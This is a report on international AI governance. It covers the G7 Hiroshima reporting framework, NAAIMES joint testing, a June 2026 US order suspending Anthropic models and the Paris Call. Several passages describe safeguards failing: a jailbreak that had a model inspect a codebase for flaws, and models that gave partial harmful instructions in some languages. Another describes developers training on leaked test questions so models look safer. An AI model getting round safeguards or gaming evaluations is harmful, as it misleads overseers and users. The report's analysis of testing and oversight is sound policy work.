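# Allied-Bloc and Universal Coordination in International AI Governance

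## Who coordinates on AI, and why scenario writers ask

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and shared practices through which states try to steer how AI is developed and used. As of December 2026, it has no single centre. The United States and its allies cooperate on testing AI systems and securing the supply of chips. The United Nations runs a dialogue and a scientific panel for all its members. China is building its own organisation, based in Shanghai, and also deals directly with the United States. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of firms can build.

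Scenario writers describe several possible futures so that governments and companies can test their plans against each one. If they reduce all this diplomacy to a single factor, the amount of international coordination, they can miss differences in who is coordinating, as two imagined worlds show.

In one scenario, the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada) run the same safety tests on every frontier model built on their territory, share the results with one another, and jointly refuse to sell advanced AI chips to China. In another, the United States and China sign an agreement, which no other country joins, to limit the size of the largest training runs and let each other's inspectors check compliance. Both scenarios require powerful states to commit to sacrifices, and a fair judge would place both near the top of a scale from "none" to "a lot"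 of coordination.

Few readers would expect the G7 and US–China scenarios to turn out alike. In the G7 scenario, the tests apply only within the bloc, so a Chinese developer that skips one breaks no agreement. The chip embargo also gives China a reason to build up its chip industry and to see talk of safety as cover for containment. American firms know their Chinese competitors aren't bound and may press their government to keep the tests light. In the US–China scenario, the two countries most able to exceed the limit have both accepted it, so neither falls behind the other by complying. The dangers are cheating and third countries that never agreed to the limit.

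These expectations could be wrong. An embargo might leave China too far behind to race, which would give the G7 time to be careful. A ceiling agreed by two governments that distrust each other might be so high that it never constrains either of them. But the expectations differ, and a single score for "coordination" doesn't show why.

Both kinds of thinking also appear outside thought experiments. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead, a view close in spirit to the G7 world. The US and Chinese governments have also taken positions on who should take part. Davutoğlu, in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, compares policy documents that the two governments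 issued within days of each other in July 2025. Washington preferred "trusted networks" of like-minded allies to multilateral cooperation, while Beijing called for inclusive global rulemaking with a role for the UN. Davutoğlu reads both documents as bids for control, legitimacy and influence. If that is right, the two powers are competing partly over the choice of members, and a planner cannot treat it as a technical detail to settle later.

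### Six terms

Allied-bloc coordination means joint rules, testing, access or controls among states aligned with the United States, without China. One example is the Hiroshima Process, the G7's 2023 initiative with a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

Universal coordination means arrangements that every state may join, including the United States and China. The clearest example is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states.

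Rival inclusion is a yes-or-no measure of whether both the United States and China participate in an arrangement, however many others belong. A pact between only those two countries would qualify, but a treaty among the other 191 UN members would not.

Breadth is the number of states that take part. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, had a breadth of 24 by the end of June 2026.

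Depth is how much an arrangement changes what its members would otherwise do. For example, an arrangement has depth if it leads a government to block a model that failed a shared test and would otherwise have been released. Depth is hard to judge from a text alone, because even a strict-sounding rule is shallow if every member already complied with it. A modest duty to report incidents can be deep if companies would otherwise have kept quiet.

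An arrangement's compute share is the percentage of the world's large-scale AI computing power located in its member states. An agreement between only the United States and China would have a compute share of about 90%, based on figures discussed below.

### Two senses of "universal"

People call an arrangement "universal" when anyone may join it, or when it includes everyone who matters, which for frontier AI mostly means the two leading powers. These senses are easy to confuse, but an arrangement can meet either one without the other. A convention open to every state could gather 150 signatures and still lack the United States. A bargain between the United States and China would include both leading powers but exclude everyone else. It is clearer to use "universal" only for the right to join and "rival inclusion" for the presence of both powers.

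Rival powers can belong to the same forum without both taking full part in it. The United States and China are both members of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' portion of APEC's 2025 summit, and that President Xi Jinping used the meeting to advance the plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed earlier that year.

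Some scholars think the United States and China already get too much attention. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, draws on an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the OECD, the African Union, ASEAN and the G20. The researchers found much the same priorities everywhere, such as algorithmic accountability, data protection and help for workers whose jobs change, although they had expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines. The methods varied. ASEAN wants people to know when an AI system affects a decision about them, whereas APEC economies rely on officials who deliberate before a system goes into use. Turbov sees these as different ways to reach the same goal, and argues that a fixation on the US–China race keeps Western governments from seeing cooperation that already exists.

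This is a fair warning about breadth, but it is less persuasive about depth. Turbov attributes the convergence to shared problems rather than negotiation, and takes this as a reason to think it will last. But the definition of depth excludes policies that each body would have adopted on its own. The shared priorities also do not include limits on frontier models or control over chips, which are the commitments that distinguish the two scenarios.

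### How planners build a grid

Scenario planners usually start with a long list of things that could go one way or another. They treat the fairly certain ones as background for every scenario and drop those that would change little. From the rest, they commonly pick two that matter a great deal and can vary independently. Each becomes a scenario axis, an uncertain factor whose possible values distinguish the imagined futures. The planners then name two contrasting values for each axis, cross the axes to get four cells, and write a story for each cell that explains how the world got there and what it is like to live in.

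A simple grid for AI might cross the amount of international coordination with the speed of AI progress:

| | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Little coordination | National rules diverge, with time to correct mistakes | Companies and states race while rules lag behind |
| Much coordination | Common rules grow step by step with the technology | Governments act jointly under severe time pressure |

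If progress is fast, a G7 club and a US–China pact both fall in the bottom right cell, and the planner writes one story to cover both. A planner who pictures the club will write about an alliance and its excluded rival, while one who pictures the pact will write about inspections and mutual suspicion. A reader who sees only the label "much coordination" cannot tell which the planner had in mind and may prepare for the wrong one.

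The obvious remedy is to add a third axis for membership, but each new axis doubles the number of stories. With two values per axis, two axes make four stories, three make eight and four make sixteen, which is more than most audiences can keep apart. Planners therefore have to ask whether membership changes outcomes enough to justify another axis, or whether they can get the same benefit with fewer stories, for instance by splitting "much coordination" into two kinds.

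The case for tracking who coordinates also depends partly on how membership and depth are related in practice. If arrangements that include both rivals were always shallow, a grid of depth against rival inclusion would have a nearly empty cell, and tracking rival inclusion would add little to tracking depth.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, treats computing power as a central factor and estimates the shares held by different world regions up to 2031. It argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI computing power. An international arrangement's leverage likewise depends on what its members control as well as on how many there are.

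### Why China's membership matters

The most widely quoted figures come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel, 40 experts mandated by the General Assembly, estimates that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world.

The panel took these numbers from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who searched public records for systems able to train large AI models. They included a system if, when it started up, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. Their dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 onwards, and they calculated the country shares from 470 systems, including some older machines, so "the top 500" only loosely describes the sample. They estimate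 that the dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity as of March 2025, though they believe the distribution is broadly representative. They also warn that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because customers abroad can rent many of these systems through the cloud.

Newer estimates put the American share at about the same level and the Chinese share lower. Customs and production data in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of trackers from the American research group Epoch AI, imply that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is lower still when measured by ownership. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

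That last number leaves out smuggled chips and the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Google's holdings of around 5 million units are roughly a quarter of the world total in the ownership data, so the median would add about three percentage points to China's share. A reasonable summary is that China holds 5% to 15%, depending on the date and on what one counts, and that the American lead is large on every measure.

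On the panel's figures, the G7 world covers between 75% and 85% of computing power, depending on how much of the 10% outside the United States and China lies in the other six G7 countries. The US–China world covers 90%. This gap is modest, and the two worlds differ more in how the excluded computing power is distributed. In the G7 world most of it is in China, under one government and with developers near the frontier, whereas in the US–China world it is scattered across 191 states. An agreement among those 191 states without either leading power would include almost every country but cover only 10% of computing power.

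China also produces more notable AI models than its share of computing power would suggest. The United Nations panel counts 59 such models from institutions based in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. China's portion is about a third of the total, more than twice its share of computing power. A planner who looked only at computing power would underestimate the effect of leaving China out.

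Compute share understates how much a broad group of allies can matter for controls on chips. The panel identifies steps in the supply chain where one firm has 80% or more of the world market. Examples are ASML in Europe, for the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia, for the chips themselves. The governments with authority over such firms host little computing power, but a chip embargo without them would have serious gaps.

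The main existing multilateral arrangements differ widely in size. Tanner and colleagues report the sizes of Pax Silica, the UN dialogue and WAICO. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) connects government bodies that work on testing AI. Direct arrangements between Washington and Beijing have only two members.

| Arrangement | Members | Date |
|---|---|---|
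| Hiroshima Process | The G7 | Begun 2023 |
| NAAIMES | Ten founding members, including the United States, Japan and the EU | Launched November 2024 |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Begun December 2025 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | First session July 2026 |
| WAICO | 29 signatory countries | Founding agreement July 2026 |

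## Shared reporting and testing among allies

The G7's Hiroshima Process and the testing network NAAIMES are the two allied arrangements dealing most directly with the safety of advanced AI. Companies in the Hiroshima Process publish accounts of how they manage risk, while government institutes in NAAIMES work out together how to test models. Neither arrangement creates legal duties, so the depth of each depends on whether it changes how the companies or institutes behave.

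### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That October they issued a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct, both voluntary. The code has 11 actions for AI developers, which the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) summarises in *Hiroshima AI Process*. They include looking for risks, watching for vulnerabilities after release, reporting publicly on AI systems, keeping those systems secure and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

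At first nobody could tell who was following the code. In March 2024 G7 ministers asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, for help, and it drew up a questionnaire. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested it that summer, and the OECD opened it for general use in February 2025.

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies had to explain how they test a system before it leaves development, whether they bring in independent experts, and how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also had to say whether they have a programme to detect insider threats. Later sections covered labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and work towards the UN's development goals.

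Almost all the questions are open-ended. A company can answer the question on testing by describing a demanding programme or a minimal one, and the answer doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. No question requires a company to name a test result that would stop a release.

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an organisation can file a report only if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is none of these, so a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could not file a report.

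A bad answer has very few consequences. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. A company could write that it does no adversarial testing and still appear on the list.

The OECD may remove an organisation that gives false information, acts inconsistently with its report or goes more than a year without submitting a new one. Removal would mean losing a web page listing that the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. OECD staff do not verify the answers, so they would presumably learn of a false one from a journalist, a researcher or a whistleblower.

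### Who reports, and what it changes

Twenty-five organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Meta and xAI did not report. Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, nine from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. They also surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users.

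The reports were hard to compare, which is a serious weakness because one of the framework's stated purposes is to let readers compare how companies reduce risk. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users.

The OECD tried to fix this in version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026. Model developers, application developers and organisations that only deploy AI can now focus on the questions relevant to their role. According to the OECD (2026), the new version also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) and is simpler for small firms. The OECD estimates that an organisation needs three to four hours to complete it.

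More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version by the launch. By 19 November the OECD listed 35 reports for 2026, including ten from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. No French organisation had reported in the first round, so the French government, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, probably recruited some of the ten. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported again. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had pledged to report but was not yet on the list. Many of the newcomers, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, are far from the frontier of AI development.

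Governments outside the G7 can support the process through the Friends Group, which Japan started in May 2024. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the group had 66 members by March 2026 and describes it as a voluntary framework of countries that support the "spirit" of the process. A separate Partners' Community includes companies and international organisations. The Friends Group has a yearly action plan, but members carry it out "on a voluntary basis". Joining places no duty on a country's AI developers, so the process has grown from seven countries to 66 without adding obligations.

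Political support for the reporting process was uneven in 2026. On 29 May the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) commended the revised questionnaire and planned talks with NAAIMES members and the OECD on making risk assessments easier to compare. The G7 leaders met at Évian less than three weeks later, and Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts did not mention the process. Companies still reported in the autumn. But the process has no penalties, so it relies on governments to keep asking companies to take part, and the United States holds the next G7 presidency, in 2027.

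The Hiroshima Process has had real but modest effects on companies. Bogen and colleagues found that companies benefited internally from preparing a report. A firm with immature procedures may notice gaps, while a larger one gets a reason to have its departments talk to one another. The leading developers had less to gain, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety policies before the questionnaire opened. A third of the first reports also relied heavily on links to material elsewhere, which suggests that much of the content was not new.

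No company is publicly known to have delayed or changed a model because of its Hiroshima report. The process is shallow by the definition of depth used here. It does leave a dated public record, so outsiders can catch a company that later departs from what it reported.

### Ten institutes and three joint tests

NAAIMES works with government testers rather than companies. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These institutes are public bodies that study the abilities and risks of advanced AI.

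The members renamed the network after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became coordinator. According to a UK government press release from that month, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members wanted to concentrate on the science of measurement, and on public trust as a condition for wider use of AI. The new name is more accurate, since the network's work so far has mainly been three joint tests and a guide to method.

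The first test was a pilot in November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on three benchmarks (standard sets of questions). In a test across 14 languages, the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and compared settings such as the maximum length of an answer, to see how the method affected the results.

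In February 2025 the members tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, which also covered cybersecurity. Singapore gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model scored the answers, and human speakers of each language checked the scores. The automated scores differed from the human judgments more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In Kiswahili, models sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

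The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and dealt with AI agents. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages. The institutes tested two models as agents and used two others to judge whether the agents had behaved safely.

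Both agents did badly. The better one behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language, and the other in about 35%. In the earlier exercise, where models only had to converse, the best scores were around 99%. The models and topics were different, so the gap is only weak evidence that agents are harder to make safe. The judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages they were too lenient.

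The British institute led the second strand, in which it, the EU and Australia tested two downloadable models on hacking exercises, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that the models had run into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so a government that took those failures as proof that a model was harmless could have been wrong.

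The institutes ran the exercise mainly to learn such lessons about method, and only secondarily to judge the models. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), lists nine participants. The United States was the only member that did not take part, although it hosts most of the world's AI computing power. The network had published no further joint test by October 2026.

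### Who runs the tests

The members do not share this work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records each institute's part in all three exercises, based on the published reports.

| Member | Exercises in which it led all or part | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
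| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in a test does not give an institute the power to decide what to test, or to repeat the test alone.

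This evidence is limited. The report on the pilot names only its three leaders, and a missing entry shows only that nobody recorded a role. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Either country may have chosen its role.

These roles also show why "Western" is a poor label for the network. Singapore, which is not a US treaty ally, has led part of every exercise, while Canada has led none. Japan and South Korea are US allies but not geographically Western, and Kenya is a lower-middle-income African country. "Allied" fits better, if it means governments that work comfortably with the United States and the United Kingdom.

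The automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The range of members is useful here because Kenyan staff could check the Kiswahili results. India is not a member, so no Indian institute was there to check the Telugu and Hindi results.

### The first common guidance

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that a computer can score, such as multiple-choice questions or written answers graded by another model.

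An evaluator first decides why the test is needed and exactly which ability it should measure, then chooses existing benchmarks that measure this ability and are neither too easy nor too hard. The evaluator next fixes the prompts, settings and scoring rules, runs the test, and looks for errors in the records. Anyone who uses automated scoring should first compare it with human judgement on a representative sample, a step the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

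Part of the guide covers elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model after training, for example with better prompts. Without it, a tester may conclude that a model lacks an ability when the prompt was just bad.

The guide does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm they otherwise could not, or how to interpret results. It leaves out much of what a government would want to know before a powerful model came out. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

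Cooperation in NAAIMES is deeper than in the Hiroshima Process in one respect, because its members have done work together that none was likely to do alone. Singapore could have translated prompts into Kiswahili, but it would have had to find its own qualified speakers to judge the answers. If the British institute had varied the settings of a hacking test by itself, it would not have learned whether colleagues elsewhere got the same results.

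The members gain knowledge from joint testing, but none has promised to act on it. They have no common pass mark and no agreement to block a model that fails. The two exercises that named their models used ones that were already public. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement on points such as clear objectives, repeatable methods and readable reports. The members had not settled how much information evaluators should share, or how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone. NAAIMES has produced some of the methods that the G7 scenario described earlier would need, but it has not created any of the obligations.

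### China's place outside the network

China's absence goes back to how the network began. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments aligned with Washington declared they would link their safety institutes, and the United States hosted the first meeting that November. China had attended the Bletchley summit in 2023 but did not sign the Seoul declaration. It also had no single institute to represent it.

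Rivalry with China was probably a bigger obstacle than that practical gap. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips, and American and British testers were examining models that companies had not yet released. They had little reason to include a government that Washington regarded as its main rival in AI.

China gained a counterpart in February 2025, when several institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association around the time of the Paris AI summit. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whereas Britain's institute is a government organisation with its own testing staff. Another participant, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the industry ministry and has its own programme for testing models.

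Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 that academy launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many applications run, at a UN technology summit in Geneva. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing abilities and benchmarks. China is outside the allied network but has begun to build its own open one. If both grow, a developer's model could pass one group's tests and fail the other's, with no agreed way to tell whether the model or the testing method caused the difference.

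Technical contact has mostly been between scientists. A Chinese nominee served on the advisory panel of the first International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley. In April 2025 researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Singapore and drew up shared priorities for safety research, including better ways to assess risk. The American institute has tested Chinese models without Chinese involvement, and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. None of this was joint testing by the American and Chinese governments' institutes.

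### Could the testers let China in?

Testing science seems the easiest part of allied cooperation to open to countries outside the bloc, because so much of it is already public. Chinese researchers can read the network's guide, and they could download the models used in its first two joint tests. The network has also tested models in Mandarin. An Australian institute did that work in the second exercise, and Chinese testers could have helped check it.

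There is also a longer-term reason to agree on how to test models. The British institute notes that small changes in method can greatly change a test's outcome. If Washington and Beijing each announced that a new model was safe, neither could judge the other's claim without a common method. Any later agreement that relied on test results would have the same problem, and the two sides would find it easier to settle the method before they were arguing about a particular model.

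The security objection is that a method for measuring a dangerous ability can also help someone to use it. Elicitation is the clearest case, because a tester who gets a model to solve more hacking tasks has also found a way to make it better at hacking. In one of the papers that accompanied the July guide, Canada's institute favours openness in general but would withhold data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with techniques for getting around safeguards.

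Secrecy also protects the tests. A developer that sees the questions in advance can train a model to answer them, and the model will then look safer or more capable than it is. Governments have reason to be careful about this with any developer, but they have fewer remedies against one in a rival state. Companies might also show less to the American and British institutes if they suspected their secrets would reach Chinese competitors.

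The objection is strongest for work on hacking, weapons and unreleased models, and much weaker for translation, scoring and statistics. The members already divide their exercises in a similar way. A Chinese institute could join a strand on languages without joining the one on cybersecurity, and could check answers in Mandarin without running a model or seeing a private test.

Kenya has worked on roughly those terms, and its experience suggests why China might refuse them. China has its own laboratories, models and testing initiative, and would probably want a say in what the network tests and how it scores the results. The United States, which did not take part in the network's latest joint test, would also have to accept China as a fellow member.

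## Access to frontier models and chips inside an allied coalition

NAAIMES gives its members knowledge, much of which they then publish. An allied coalition can also offer what economists call club goods, which many members can enjoy at once but which the coalition can withhold from outsiders. Examples include the use of a frontier model, a supply of advanced chips and quick passage through customs.

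Sharing frontier models and chips with allies appeals to Washington because it provides leverage. A government that wants access has a reason to accept conditions, such as guarding the technology against theft or refusing to resell it to China. A member that breaks the conditions can lose its access, so the coalition does not need a court to punish it. But the arrangement depends on members believing that they will keep their access if they comply, and in June 2026 the US government gave its allies reason to doubt that.

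### The order of 12 June

In June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had two new frontier models. Fable 5 was available to the public, while the more capable Mythos 5 was reserved for people defending computer systems against attack. On 12 June, the US government issued Anthropic an order covering both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

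*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department based the order on export controls, which governments use to restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. American rules have long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which helps explain why the order covered people living there.

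Anthropic switched both models off that evening for all customers, including Americans. It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, since an online service usually collects a customer's email address and card details but not their nationality. Any plan to give allies special access would face the same difficulty. Companies would have to check each user's nationality or location, or serve only organisations that a government had vetted.

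In its letter, the government did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the method had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new frontier releases. The company had just lost its main product when it gave this account, but the government's letter included no technical case to counter Anthropic's claims.

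Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through an open process set out in law and based on technical facts, but that this order did not meet that standard.

Britain's position was the most awkward for anyone hoping to build a coalition on access. Its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside the US government and private testers. The joint exercises in NAAIMES never reached this kind of close cooperation on an unreleased model. The order still made no exception for Britain. By Anthropic's description, British officials who had tested the model in May had no more right to use it in mid-June than Chinese officials did.

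The government restored access in two steps. In a letter dated Friday 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Fortune (2026). The government had approved this select group of organisations. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on Fable 5 the following Tuesday, 18 days after imposing them. Customers began to regain access the next day.

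The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. At the time of the release, Axios reported that it was unclear what the company had changed to address the department's concerns, particularly those about foreign nationals. Allied governments therefore regained access to the model without learning what might lead Washington to withdraw it again.

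The US government could also limit access without issuing an order. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government. A recent executive order had given the administration until August to create standard benchmarks for the security risks of new models, but in June allies had no published test they could use to predict whether they would have access to the next American model.

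### What leaders and executives wanted at Évian

Both Anthropic models were still offline on Wednesday 17 June, when the G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. European leaders used the occasion to ask for access. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called it a matter of "mutual interest" that Europeans could safely use the best models. She pointed out that Europe and the United States already rely on each other's technology and have connected financial systems. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said he hoped for intensive coordination with Washington and that Europe also had to catch up.

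Diplomats were discussing an arrangement that would give "trusted partners" broader access to the most advanced models. G7 countries could then use those models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China. The partners might be countries or companies, according to Reuters reporting cited by The National.

Allies could count on more if Washington gave trusted-partner status to whole countries rather than to individual organisations. If France were a trusted partner, its hospitals, ministries and start-ups could all plan on having the models. If Washington approved organisations one at a time, it could accept a French bank and turn down a French ministry, and the French government would have no general promise to rely on. The Commerce Department's letter nine days later used the term "trusted partners" for approved organisations, so the first trusted partners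 were organisations rather than countries.

Two people familiar with the discussion told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models, on a trade in chips and critical components that excluded China, and on the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition.

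Amodei's proposal comes closest to a club good because it specifies both what members would get and who would be denied it. Hassabis put more weight on standards. Axios' *New global order* confirmed his remarks calling for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Such a body could set tests for its members' models without withholding anything from anyone.

Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum that would establish globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of AI systems' capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. Testing standards become more useful as more countries adopt them, unlike access to frontier models and chips, which is worth more to a coalition's members if their rivals lack it. Altman's wording left open whether China would take part.

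The three men were closer in their views than their proposals suggest. Axios reports that all of them urged Western powers to work together so that democracies would continue to lead in AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said other leaders in the room had acknowledged that the United States could take the main role in setting standards. The three men's companies also stood to gain from a coalition that kept allied markets open to them, particularly Anthropic, which was negotiating with the Commerce Department that week to get its models back.

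Altman told the leaders that OpenAI respected the sovereignty of the democracies represented there but was an American company, governed by American law. Coming less than a week after the order against Anthropic, his statement described the main weakness of any access agreement that allies might make with a company. OpenAI could sign a contract with the German government and still have to cut that government off if the Commerce Department ordered it to.

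The lunch produced no binding commitments or regulatory announcements. People who described it to reporters called it a conversation rather than a negotiation. The G7 leaders did issue a statement on protecting children online, but the Évian summit ended without an agreed definition of "trusted partners".

### The Paris Call

On 9 November France gathered governments and companies to sign a text on AI safety, which the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nine states signed that day, according to the list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026): Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The list includes only four of the G7 countries and omits the United States, Germany and Italy.

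Nine companies signed as well, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. Google and Meta are not on the list.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to set up a public repository that could hold testing tools and methods. NAAIMES could help make those methods available to countries in more regions.

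The second area was responsibility. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to keep a way to shut a model down, even during training or when only their own staff are using it. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing safeguards from models that anyone can download. Governments recognised a need for clear law on who is liable when an AI system causes large-scale damage across a border.

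The third was early warning. Signatories would share information on serious incidents, including cases where developers lose control of an AI system, and governments would give whistleblowers a confidential way to report concerns.

Some of these promises go beyond the Hiroshima Process, where companies only describe what they already do. The duty to be able to stop a model during training is fairly specific, and an outside evaluator could check it. Other promises are much looser, such as developers' support for independent evaluation "where appropriate" and the signatories' agreement to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reporting. None of the promises has a deadline or a penalty.

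The Call is limited because the United States has not signed it. According to the United Nations panel's figures, the nine signatory states together host less than 10% of large-scale AI computing power. American companies fill part of the gap by signing for themselves. But the Call leaves safety standards to "competent national authorities", and the most important of those authorities for Anthropic and OpenAI are American.

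The Paris Call also does not settle the June dispute. In its opening lines, the signatories say they want AI to be widely available, but none of them gained a right to use anyone's model. If the US government repeated its 12 June order, Anthropic would again have to obey, and having signed the Call would not protect Norway or Japan.

### Pax Silica's three declarations

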